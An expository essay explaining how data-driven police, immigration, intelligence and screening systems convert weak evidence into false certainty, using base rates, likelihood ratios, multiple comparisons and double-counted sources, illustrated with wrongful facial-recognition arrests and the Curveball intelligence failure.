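# How data-driven decision systems turn noisy evidence into false certainty

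## What false operational certainty is

Police forces, welfare agencies, intelligence services and armed forces use decision systems, which are software that turns data into scores, alerts, rankings or recommendations that the organisation acts on. The data are rarely accurate and complete, because clerks mistype, people move house and cameras capture only part of a face. False operational certainty arises when staff treat a claim based on such data as settled and stop checking it, although the evidence is too weak to justify stopping. Statisticians, psychologists and organisational researchers have each studied parts of this problem, mostly under other names.

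### From a score of 0.7 to "confirmed"

In an invented case, an enforcement agency is looking for a man with an outstanding warrant. In March he tells a clinic receptionist that he lives in a flat on Mill Lane (the observation), and she types the address into the clinic's database (the record). He moves out in May. In September the agency's software finds the entry and gives the flat a score of 0.7, which is above the 0.6 threshold for showing an alert on an analyst's map. The analyst copies the address into a planning form that offers two labels, "confirmed" and "unconfirmed". Nobody can schedule a visit to an unconfirmed address, so she picks "confirmed". Her supervisor reviews the form, finds nothing out of place, and signs it. At six in the morning a team forces the door of the flat on an order that lists the address as confirmed.

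Nobody learned anything new about where he lived between the score and the order. The chance of error was still three in ten at the door, as it had been on the map, but the paperwork no longer included it.

Some of this loss is deliberate. According to *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025), many business systems keep uncertainty out as a matter of policy. Staff deal with doubts before they make an entry, and an accepted entry then counts as certain. That works in accounting, where somebody does resolve the doubts first, but the clinic's receptionist established only what the man told her in March.

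*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty is lost in chains of AI programs that hand work to one another. A program may rate two options almost equally or strongly favour one, but the next program receives only the chosen option, so it cannot tell a near-tie from a confident choice. When the researchers passed a signal of the original uncertainty along with the choice, overconfidence fell in every language model they tested. Their experiments involved no police analysts, and they were testing a remedy they favour. Still, a form with two boxes loses the same information, because 0.61 and 0.99 are both recorded as "confirmed". Organisation theorists have an older term, uncertainty absorption, for passing on a conclusion without the doubts behind it.

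The purpose of a score can also change along the way. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between using a statement of uncertainty for diagnosis, to decide what deserves a look, and using it for control, to decide what happens next. It notes that the use can change while the statement stays about the same thing. The 0.7 on the map was a reason to look at Mill Lane, but by the time it was on the order, it was being used as a reason to break in.

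Address scores of this kind exist. Drawing on internal material from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described a tool by the software company Palantir that maps potential deportation targets and gives each person's current address a "confidence score". Later that month, 404 Media published a version of the tool's user guide with an article, *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, which traces the score to data from the federal health department and other agencies. How much weight officers give the score is a separate question, and neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security answered when Fortune (2026) asked how ICE uses the tool.

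The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reconstructs a wrongful arrest in St. Louis, the better-documented example of the whole chain from observation to action. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face in a blurry video, and a detective uploaded a still from it to a program that searches more than 250,000 mug shots. The program returned several people who resembled the attacker, and the detective built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin. Officers showed photographs to the guard, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He first pointed to another man and chose Gatlin after prompting. In the complaint, police wrote only that Gatlin "has been identified".

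Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge then barred the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The city's own policy had warned officers that search results were "nonscientific", but the document used to jail him did not mention that doubt.

The Post found that 15 of the 23 police departments with records detailed enough to judge had arrested people whom the software suggested without any independent evidence tying them to the crime. These figures don't show how often such arrests happen, because they count departments rather than arrests and cover only departments that released usable records. Officers' checks on the software's matches were often weak. The reporters' summary on the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* page describes officers "confirming" matches by comparing the faces themselves or by showing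 a witness a line-up. The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests, and the ACLU of Georgia, a civil-liberties group, has since put the number at more than a dozen.

### Noisy evidence

Evidence is noisy when it varies or is wrong for reasons unrelated to the fact it is meant to measure. Noise takes four common forms, which need different remedies.

Random error scatters readings around the true value. Early in the Iraq war, for example, satellite coordinates for targets were often accurate only to within 100 metres, according to *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's study of military decision systems for the International Committee of the Red Cross. If errors are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the scatter by √*n*, so averaging four readings halves it.

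Averaging does not reduce systematic error, because the error pushes every reading the same way. In some countries, for example, road crews dig at night because it is cooler. Holland Michel points out in the Just Security essay *The Machine Got it Wrong?* that software which treats roadside digging as a sign of bomb-planting can mark these crews as insurgents. More nights of footage would only add more misidentifications.

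Outdated records are hard to spot because they were once correct. The Mill Lane entry has no typing errors and would pass any format check.

Missing data are harder still, because nothing on the screen marks the gap. According to the ICRC study, if a sensor cannot detect hidden objects, their absence from the data does not prove that none are on the ground. The St. Louis database included only people whom police had arrested before. Gatlin's lawyer complained that the program would look for the closest face in that group whether or not the attacker was in it.

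### Base rates, likelihood ratios and calibration

Where might a figure like 0.7 come from? Suppose the agency has gone back over many candidate addresses and found that half were current. That half is the *base rate*, the share of all cases examined that truly are what the system looks for. Suppose also that a clinic record turns up for 70 per cent of the current addresses and 30 per cent of the stale ones. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The Royal Society's *The Use of Statistics in Legal Proceedings*, a primer for courts, treats this ratio as a way to express how much a piece of evidence proves. Guidance for forensic experts and lawyers on the site of the Isaac Newton Institute, a mathematics centre, recommends it too, "when used with care". Multiplying the odds before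 the evidence by the ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 : 1) × 7/3 = 7 : 3

Odds of seven to three are a probability of 0.7. In a city where tenants change flats often, perhaps only one candidate address in five is current. The clinic record is equally strong evidence there, but the odds start at 1 : 4 and end at 7 : 12, a probability of about 37 per cent. Software that still returns 0.7 in that city is badly wrong, even if every record in it is accurate.

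People readily forget the base rate. In an Open University example, a suspect called Josip has the same blood type as the culprit, a type found in one person in a hundred. 10,000 people could have committed the crime, so about 100 of them would match, and the match alone gives Josip about a one in a hundred chance of being the culprit. Someone who ignores the base rate, here one culprit among 10,000 people, may conclude that he is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Nearly all the matches are *false positives*, which are cases a system flags although they are not what it looks for.

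*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims made with it prove true. Medical researchers use the word in much the same way: *An Iterative and Collaborative End-to-End Methodology Applied to Digital Mental Health* defines it for doctors as the match between perceived and actual diagnostic accuracy. For a score *s* between 0 and 1, the condition is

P(claim is true | score = *s*) = *s*

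If scores are calibrated, a share *s* of the cases scored *s* should prove true. Of 100 addresses scored 0.7, about 70 should be current. Checking this requires a batch of cases with known outcomes, so it can't be done for a single address. A calibrated system also isn't necessarily useful. If half of all addresses were current, software that scored every address 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between two flats.

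A confidence score often reflects how closely something resembles patterns the system has processed before. The ICRC study calls it an "imperfect metric" of whether the thing is true in a particular case. The study also cites a 2021 report by the news site Defense One about an Air Force targeting program that supposedly had a success rate of 90 per cent, when the real rate was closer to 25 per cent.

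The same test applies to labels as to scores. In practice, "confirmed" works as a score close to 1. If only 70 of 100 addresses labeled "confirmed" are current, the label overstates the evidence by almost 30 percentage points, even if the underlying score was well calibrated.

### The definition and its limits

Operational certainty means acting on a claim as if it were settled, so that nobody checks it further. It is *false* when the evidence for the claim is too weak to justify ending the checks. Both definitions concern what people do, even if they have private doubts. The analyst, the supervisor and the team leader on Mill Lane might each have doubted the address and still treated it as settled.

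False operational certainty is similar to what medicine calls premature closure. *Perception of the usability and implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* describes premature closure as ending the search for a diagnosis before fully verifying one. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes it as accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information. Premature closure is a clinician's habit of mind, but false operational certainty can come from a form or database rule that treats a question as settled when everyone involved would have left it open.

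How weak is too weak depends on what happens next. Another check is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the claim is true, *q* the chance that the check would expose a wrong claim, *H* the harm of acting on one, and *c* the cost of the check, delay included. Say that an afternoon watching the flat costs 300 dollars and would expose a wrong address four times in five, and that a raid on the wrong family does 20,000 dollars of harm. The left side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 20,000, or 4,800 dollars, and the check is plainly worth it. For posting a letter to the same address, 0.7 is plenty. The definition therefore contains a judgement of value as well as a statistical one, and two agencies could agree on every probability and still disagree about when to stop checking.

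False operational certainty is easy to confuse with inaccuracy, but it can arise even when a system's output is correct. Jason Vernau spent three days in custody in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, after police ran a bank's camera image through facial recognition. The Washington Post reported that the software correctly identified Vernau, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. He had been in the branch that day to cash a genuine cheque for $1,500. A better algorithm would not have prevented the mistake. His lawyer said that police never checked the time-stamp or his accounts.

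False precision is also a different fault. Data & Society's *The Inescapability of Uncertainty* gives the example of a bathroom scale that measures to the nearest ounce, though its owner still can't know from the reading whether losing a pound since yesterday means anything. A score of 0.7134 for Mill Lane would be falsely precise, but harmless if someone went to look. The label "Confirmed" can create false certainty even though it has no decimals.

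People can act on thin evidence without false certainty. Suppose forecasters give a town a 30 percent chance of flooding. Evacuation would cost 2 million dollars and would prevent 40 million in losses if the flood came, so it would prevent an expected 12 million in losses. The mayor is right to order it, and would be at any chance of flooding above 5 percent. She can still tell residents that the flood will probably not come, and if the town stays dry, her decision was still correct. O'Reilly's *Decision-Making in a Time of Crisis* gives the example of a blackjack player who doubles his bet on an 11, the statistically sound play, loses the hand, and wrongly concludes that the advice was bad. Officials would show false certainty only if they began to treat the flood as a fact, for example by no longer reading the river gauges.

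A lucky guess is also false operational certainty, even though the claim turns out to be true. Suppose an analyst has three possible flats and no evidence that favours any of them. He picks one, enters it as "confirmed", and the team finds its man there. The evidence gave that address only one chance in three when he marked it "confirmed". The success may do harm later, because a colleague who sees in the file that the address proved correct might copy a method that fails two times in three.

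### Removing uncertainty and reducing it

The charge against decision systems is that they tend to hide uncertainty without reducing it. A neighbour's report that the man left in May reduces uncertainty because it makes Mill Lane much less likely. Replacing 0.7 with a word hides the uncertainty but leaves the odds unchanged. In Project Syndicate's *The Dangers of Data-Based Certainty*, the economist Diane Coyle made a similar point about official statistics. She wrote that researchers take care over the limits of their data, but that false certainty tends to grow as the figures get closer to political decisions. This is an experienced observer's impression rather than a measurement. There is also some doubt that no software can reduce. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of what an enemy will do next, and calls certainty about it an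 impossible goal.

The rival claim is that these systems often leave decisions better informed than unaided human work does. Tretter (2025), in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts*, accepts that they can reduce uncertainty by analysing complex situations, but lists "false illusions of certainty" among their dangers. The ICRC has said that faster and wider analysis may help commanders comply with the law and spare civilians, though this is an expectation rather than a trial result. Unaided judgement also has a poor record. According to a count cited by The Washington Post, 986 US exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved mistaken witnesses. Facial recognition is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but nobody has independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing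 from a list.

Both claims can be true of the same software. For example, officers working from paper files might pick the right flat 50 times in 100. Because they know they are often wrong, they watch each flat first, which exposes four in five of the wrong addresses, so they force 10 wrong doors. With the software, they pick the right flat 70 times in 100. If they stop watching flats because the software labels an address "confirmed", they force 30 wrong doors, compared with six if they keep watching.

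## Rare events, large searches and chance patterns

In the Mill Lane example, half of the candidate addresses were current, and in the city where tenants move often, one in five were. Other decision systems look for much rarer things, such as one terrorist among millions of air passengers. When the target is that rare, most alerts are wrong even if the detector is very accurate.

### Why most alerts about rare things are wrong

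Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Its detector flags 99 per cent of the plotters and, by mistake, 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 plotters and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, for a total of 10,098 alerts. The *positive predictive value*, which is the share of alerts that are correct, is 99 ÷ 10,098, or just under 1 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the figure for any detector:

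positive predictive value = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate (here 0.0001), *d* the share of true cases that the detector flags (0.99) and *f* the share of other cases that it flags (0.01). In odds, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, and it moves the odds from 1 : 9,999 to 1 : 101. So an alert is strong evidence, since it makes a person nearly a hundred times more likely to be a plotter. The person is still almost certainly innocent, because the odds were so long to begin with.

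Flagging all 100 plotters would hardly help, because it would add one correct alert and leave the 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would leave only about 100 false alerts, so about half of all alerts would be correct. As a rough rule, most alerts are wrong when the false positive rate is higher than the base rate.

A vendor could truthfully call this detector 99 per cent accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99.99 per cent accurate on the same population, because it would be wrong only about the 100 plotters.

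If the agency runs a second test of the same quality on the 10,098 flagged people, it will flag 98 of the 99 plotters and about 100 of the 9,999 others. This raises the positive predictive value to about 50 per cent but misses one more plotter. It works only if the two tests make their mistakes independently, which they won't if both rely on the same faulty record. The problem of false alarms also shrinks quickly as the false-positive rate falls, though few real systems come close to one false positive in 10,000 people. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, therefore overstated it when it used the same million-person example to argue against screening air passengers and said the problem "cannot be avoided, even with improved accuracy".

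### Chance patterns

So far, the agency has known what it was looking for. Often the software also has to find the pattern, and a large enough search will find patterns in pure noise.

A statistical test at the 5 per cent level gives a positive result 5 per cent of the time when there is nothing to find. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one comes out positive is

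1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level and no real effects exist, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 64 per cent. With 100 tests, the chance is over 99 per cent. Statisticians call this the problem of *multiple comparisons*.

Software can easily make thousands of comparisons. A police tool, for example, might look for circumstances in which burglaries rise. If it checks 40 variables, such as rainfall, paydays and football fixtures, in 25 districts and over six time windows, from a day to a month, it makes 6,000 comparisons. Even if none of the variables has anything to do with burglary, about 300 comparisons will pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level, and about six will pass at the 0.1 per cent level. The tool ranks its results, and the top one is that burglaries in one district go up in the three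 days after a home match. The analyst sees a steep graph with an impressive significance level, but she doesn't see the other 5,999 comparisons. She can also easily think of an explanation, since people leave their houses empty to watch football.

The time windows overlap, so the comparisons are not independent and the formula above no longer gives the exact chance of a false finding. The expected number of false findings is still 5 per cent of the comparisons, however much the windows overlap.

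Analysts can do the same thing by hand. Suppose someone tries a seven-day window, then ten days, then weekends only, and stops when an effect appears. They have made three comparisons and will probably report only one.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each has to pass at 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false finding falls to about 5 per cent. But the analyst needs to know the number of tests, and the stricter standard will hide some real but weak patterns. Checking the pattern on new data doesn't require knowing that number. Of the 300 chance findings about burglary, only about 15 would pass the same test again on next year's records.

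An alert from a detector built on a chance pattern has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the agency no evidence about the person flagged, however many records the detector used.

### The case against mining data for terrorists

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, used both problems against a popular idea of the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They had no quarrel with starting from a known suspect and tracing his links to other people. They objected to searching the records of a whole population for patterns that would reveal unknown terrorists. Their argument runs as follows:

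1. Predictive software needs many past examples. Retailers learn from millions of customers, and even fraud detection draws on thousands of known frauds a year.
2. Terrorism provides too few examples. A major attack happens only once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last in planning and execution.
3. Searching for anything unusual is no substitute. Everyone is unusual in some way, and terrorists can take care to behave normally.
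4. The software will therefore do no better than commercial data mining, in which typically more than 90 per cent of the people targeted do not respond.
5. A wrong guess costs a marketer perhaps a dollar. In a terrorism inquiry it costs investigators time that they could have spent on real leads, and it costs an innocent person his privacy.

They concluded that such searches would waste resources and threaten civil liberties. To show how many false alarms to expect, they imagined a medical test with the same error rates as the detector above, for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. Testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 sick people and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. They also cited law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a 99 per cent accurate search for the 19 hijackers would produce some three million suspects.

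Jonas and Harper's one real example is a list that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, drew up in the days after the September 11 attacks. Asher used his computers to look for people with traits he thought suggested ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. The search produced 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper pointed out that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

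The same figures can also support the case for the list, since five in 1,200 is one in 240, whereas 19 hijackers among 300 million people is about one in 16 million. If Asher could have drawn up the list in August 2001, it would have been a very good place to start looking. But he chose his criteria after the attacks, and criteria that fit a known group tend to do much worse on the next one. The list is therefore poor evidence about whether software could have found the hijackers in advance.

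Jonas and Harper's alternative, following leads from known suspects, fits the history well. The US authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had taken out California driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi's address was in the San Diego phone book. Following these leads might well have disrupted the plot, though the method needs a suspect to start from.

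Kim Taipale, who directed a research centre on technology and security policy, replied to them a month later before a US Senate committee. Taipale (2007) accepted their arithmetic in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. In his example, a classifier with 99.9 per cent accuracy searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists and flags 2,997 of them, along with 299,997 innocent people. But he objected that nobody sensible would run one test on one database and then treat everyone it flagged as a terrorist.

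He argued that the useful measure is *lift*, meaning how much more common true cases are in the selected group than in the population. Suppose a shop would get a 2.5 per cent response by writing to a whole town, and 5 per cent by writing only to a chosen half. Writing to the chosen half gets the same customers for half the postage, and it doesn't matter that 95 per cent of the letters get no response. Investigators could likewise use a weak ranking to decide where to look first.

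Because there are few past attacks to learn from, Taipale proposed looking for the crimes and preparations that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. These give software more examples, but they reintroduce the base rate problem, because most people who steal identities or move money are not preparing an attack.

Taipale wanted screening to proceed in stages, with inexpensive tests first and more accurate, more intrusive ones for those who remain. For example, software could find frequent-flyer accounts shared by several people, then keep only those connected to a suspected terrorist, such as by a phone number that suspects had used before. The second step relies on a known suspect, so it is close to the link-tracing that Jonas and Harper recommended. Taipale also quoted an earlier blog post in which Jonas called data mining "quite useful" for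 deciding which of many people with expired visas to pursue first. The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests, since both would let a computer rank people but not decide who is a terrorist.

### When a low predictive value is good enough

The value of a ranking depends largely on how an agency follows up on the names. In the million-person example, if a clerk can check each of the 10,098 alerts against existing records in ten minutes, the whole list takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly one working year. If that check is as good as the second test described earlier, it leaves about 200 people, half of them plotters, and investigators can spend days on each. If the agency skipped the check and put everyone flagged under surveillance for two days, it would need almost a hundred working years.

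Taipale's reply therefore holds when follow-up is cheap, can clear people, and does them little harm in the meantime. The ranking must also beat random selection on new cases, which is hard to establish for terrorism. The National Research Council's expert committee report *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) explains that agencies generally do not know who in a database is a terrorist, so they can't find out how well a ranking works. A tax office can test its ranking more easily, since an audit usually shows whether a return was false.

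The committee thought searches for known patterns of attack planning could be useful, but it rejected searches for anything unusual because the false leads would probably overwhelm any reasonable number of investigators. It found pattern-based mining useful "primarily if not exclusively" for helping people decide where to send scarce investigators, and it said that officials should never arrest or search anyone, or deny anyone rights, on such a result alone. If an agency acts on the result alone, the share of its actions that are correct equals the search's predictive value, which is low.

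European passenger screening is done in stages. Police units compare airline bookings with databases of wanted people and with risk criteria, such as an oddly long and expensive route. According to the European Commission (2020), the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers in 2019. Staff then reviewed these cases and passed on 0.11 per cent of passengers to the authorities. Review therefore ruled out about four in five flagged passengers that year, and about five in six in 2018, based on that year's figures.

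That yield is much higher than 1 per cent, probably because the system looks for many kinds of serious crime and relies heavily on comparing names with a list rather than guessing at intentions. A match that survives the review does not prove guilt, so the share of flagged passengers who had done something wrong may be lower still. Many of the errors have mundane causes. *Passenger data at German police* describes a German system that produced 78,179 matches in 2020, often because two people had similar names and the airline had not supplied a date of birth.

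When the EU's Court of Justice considered these error rates in 2022, it acknowledged a "fairly substantial number" of false positives and held that the system's suitability essentially depends on proper checking by people (Verfassungsblog, 2023). EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* cites the same error rate, five in six, as evidence that the automated analysis is unsuitable. The court's answer is better if staff check matches thoroughly and passengers lose nothing in the meantime. Even then, millions of innocent travellers have their data searched, and whether that is acceptable cannot be decided from the system's predictive value.

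### Why a face search always finds someone

Face recognition is harder to judge, because under good conditions its matches are nearly always right.

The software turns each face into a list of numbers, gives every pair of faces a similarity score, and counts a pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. If two photographs of different people have a one in a million chance of scoring above the threshold, a search of *N* photographs will produce an average of *N* ÷ 1,000,000 false matches. With 250,000 mug shots, about the size of the St. Louis database, roughly one search in five will produce at least one false match. With 12 million, each search will produce about 12.

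The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition programs, defines the false positive rate of a search as depending on both the number of people in the database and the threshold (NIST, 2021). An agency with a bigger database can raise the threshold to compensate, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. A bigger database also contains closer lookalikes, so an officer comparing faces by eye will find the wrong candidates harder to reject.

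Police often search with no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes "identification", in which the software returns only candidates above a threshold and may return nobody, from "investigation", in which the threshold is zero. An investigation search returns the most similar faces in the database, however poor the resemblance. If police have never photographed the culprit, the list will contain only innocent people, and it will look the same as any other list.

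Accuracy tests of face recognition mostly measure how often an algorithm misses people who are in the database. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15 per cent of them when it was set so that one in a thousand searches for people not in the database produced a false match. The newest results appear to be better, although the account comes from the vendor itself. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned company, announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest tests, including one with 12 million people in the database, and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 per cent since 2025.

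If NEC's figures applied to 1,000 police searches in which half the culprits were in the database, the software would correctly name 499 of the 500 culprits in the database and return about one false match in every 2,000 searches, for a positive predictive value of 99.9 per cent. A base rate of one half is high, so there is no base-rate problem here.

Without a threshold, each of the 500 searches for culprits outside the database returns a list headed by an innocent person. Even if the software puts every other culprit first on his list, half of the top names are wrong. Poor images lead to more errors. NIST noted in 2020 that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mug shots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. A still from a shop camera has none of these advantages.

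The rare-event problem recurs when cameras check everyone who comes through a door. Suppose a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of banned people, at the same rate of one false match in a thousand. It will get about 70 false alerts a week. If one banned person returns each week, about one alert in 70 will be correct, although the same algorithm was right 99.9 per cent of the time when police used it to search for culprits.

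### Arrests on a match

In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes the investigation, largely from the resulting lawsuit. An officer used his phone to photograph security footage on a screen, and the pictures showed a blurred, partly shadowed face. A facial recognition search using these pictures returned Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away, as a 93 per cent match. A match score like this normally measures how similar two images are. The chance that Dillon was the man also depended on whether the real culprit was in the database, which nobody knew.

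The police could have sought better evidence. The man was collecting an order placed in advance, so the restaurant chain probably had his account and payment details, but the lawsuit says that police never asked for them. The manager recognised him as a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived at the other end of the state. Images from the man's earlier visits might also have shown his face more clearly. Police could have sought a warrant for Dillon's phone location too. They did search licence-plate camera records, which showed none of Dillon's cars in the town within 48 hours of the incident. That was a reason to keep checking, although it didn't clear him, since a camera can miss a car.

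They arrested Dillon in August 2024. Reason calls the match the only evidence against him, but WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026), from a Florida public radio station, adds that a restaurant employee had picked his photograph out of a line-up. That identification added less evidence than it seemed to, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man on the video, and a witness was likely to notice the resemblance too. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work that day. A call to his employer before the arrest might have quickly cleared him.

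Angela Lipps of Tennessee makes similar allegations against police in Fargo, North Dakota. Officers arrested her in July 2025 over bank thefts about 1,200 miles from her home, and she spent six months in jail. According to the complaint, as summarised in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had never been to North Dakota, no bank witness had identified her, and no record or transaction tied her to the thefts. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma also spent six months in jail, over bank frauds in Maryland. OECD's *Facial Recognition AI Misidentifies Woman, Leading to Wrongful Six-Month Incarceration* (2026), an entry in a log of AI incidents, attributes her arrest to a match that the authorities had not properly verified.

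In Reno, Nevada, a casino's facial recognition cameras matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents that contradicted the match, including a driving licence with his name and photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with staff at the motor-vehicle department, and that a sergeant advised arresting him so that his fingerprints could be used to identify him. The officer has since testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and he had none. He had trusted a casino alert over a government document, even though the document was much more likely to be right.

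The Washington Post counted eight known cases in January 2025, and in June 2026 Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counted Dillon as the fifteenth. Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, though Dillon is white, and the top-ranked algorithms now show only small differences between demographic groups in NIST's tests. Fifteen is a minimum, since OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that few disclosure rules require police to reveal such cases. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed.

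Some police departments have cut back on face recognition. Detroit police, whose matches led to three wrongful arrests, agreed to stricter rules in a 2024 settlement, and OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026) reports that their searches have fallen 91 per cent since 2023. Courts have begun to act as well. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not yet found the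 detective liable. According to the complaint, the department's own policy already held that a match was a lead and could not establish identity by itself.

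## Counting the same evidence more than once

Anyone who treated the line-up in Robert Dillon's case as independent confirmation of the software's match counted the same resemblance twice. Software that merges records from many sources can make this mistake on a large scale, and the resulting score looks the same as one supported by independent sources.

### Multiplying the odds

*Data fusion* is the combining of records or sensor readings from several sources into one picture. For a yes-or-no claim, the calculation extends the one for Mill Lane:

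odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of one report. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a warehouse holds illegal weapons. Three informants then report weapons there, and each is ten times more likely to do so if the weapons exist than if they don't. The odds go from 1 : 99 to 1,000 : 99, a probability of 91 per cent. Later she learns that two of the informants were only repeating what the first had told them. They would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are 10 : 99, and the probability is 9 per cent.

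Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent *given the truth*, meaning that one report wouldn't help someone who already knew what was in the warehouse to predict the next. Such reports still tend to agree, because real weapons in the warehouse make all three informants more likely to mention them. But the reports are not independent in this sense if the second informant repeats whatever the first one says.

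Even a chance that a second informant copied the first makes the second report much weaker evidence, because copying repeats any mistake, while informants working separately rarely make the same one. An informant working alone might report weapons 50 per cent of the time when they exist and 5 per cent of the time when they don't, a ratio of ten. With an even chance that the second informant simply repeats the first, a first report of weapons will be followed by a matching one 75 per cent of the time if the weapons exist and 52.5 per cent of the time if they don't, so the second report has a ratio of only 1.4. With a one in ten chance of copying, the ratio is 3.8.

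### How copies come to look like confirmation

In circular reporting, a claim returns to the agency that first made it. That agency shares the claim with a second, which puts it in a report without naming the source. A third agency cites the report, and the first mistakes the citation for independent confirmation.

Robots that share position estimates can also count the same evidence more than once. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that when a robot combines an estimate with a copy of that estimate as if the two were independent, the stated variance, which is the square of the typical error, halves although the robot has measured nothing new. Two robots that keep sending each other their estimates keep repeating this mistake. If both start with a variance of one square metre, the stated variance after each message is 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/8, 1/13 and 1/21. After six messages, one robot's stated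 error is about 22 centimetres, but the two original readings justify an error no smaller than about 71 centimetres.

Sharing records between databases also duplicates evidence. Suppose the clinic in the Mill Lane example shares its patient records with an insurer, and a data broker buys the insurer's list. The agency's software now finds the man's address in three databases. If it applies the likelihood ratio of 7/3 once for each database, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. But all three records come from a single entry by one receptionist, so the evidence still supports only 70 per cent. A careful analyst could make the same mistake if she found the address in a second database and took that as confirmation.

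Sensors can share a fault without sharing any data. Ten drones that use the same inaccurate map will all place a target too far north. If the errors of every pair of equally accurate sensors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* of them is worth as much as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sensors are worth 1.8 independent sensors, and no number of them is worth more than two.

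Readers can mistake a summary for new evidence when it is stored with its sources. Suppose an analyst condenses five reports into a page and files the page in the same database. The next search returns six documents, and the summary may look the most authoritative because it is the best written.

### Curveball

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies relied on one man for their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He was an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had defected and was talking to German intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that a presidential commission later found the CIA had no access to him. It also found that the Germans passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on it between January 2000 and September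 2001.

A hundred reports from one person are worth somewhat more than one, because analysts can check them for contradictions. But the reports can't confirm one another, since all of them may be false if the person is lying. Curveball turned out to have made his story up, and the commission found that the DIA had not even tried to validate his reporting. It also found that his account of the mobile laboratories had made the agencies more certain that Iraq had biological weapons. In the late 1990s they had judged that Iraq could have them, and in October 2002 they stated that it did.

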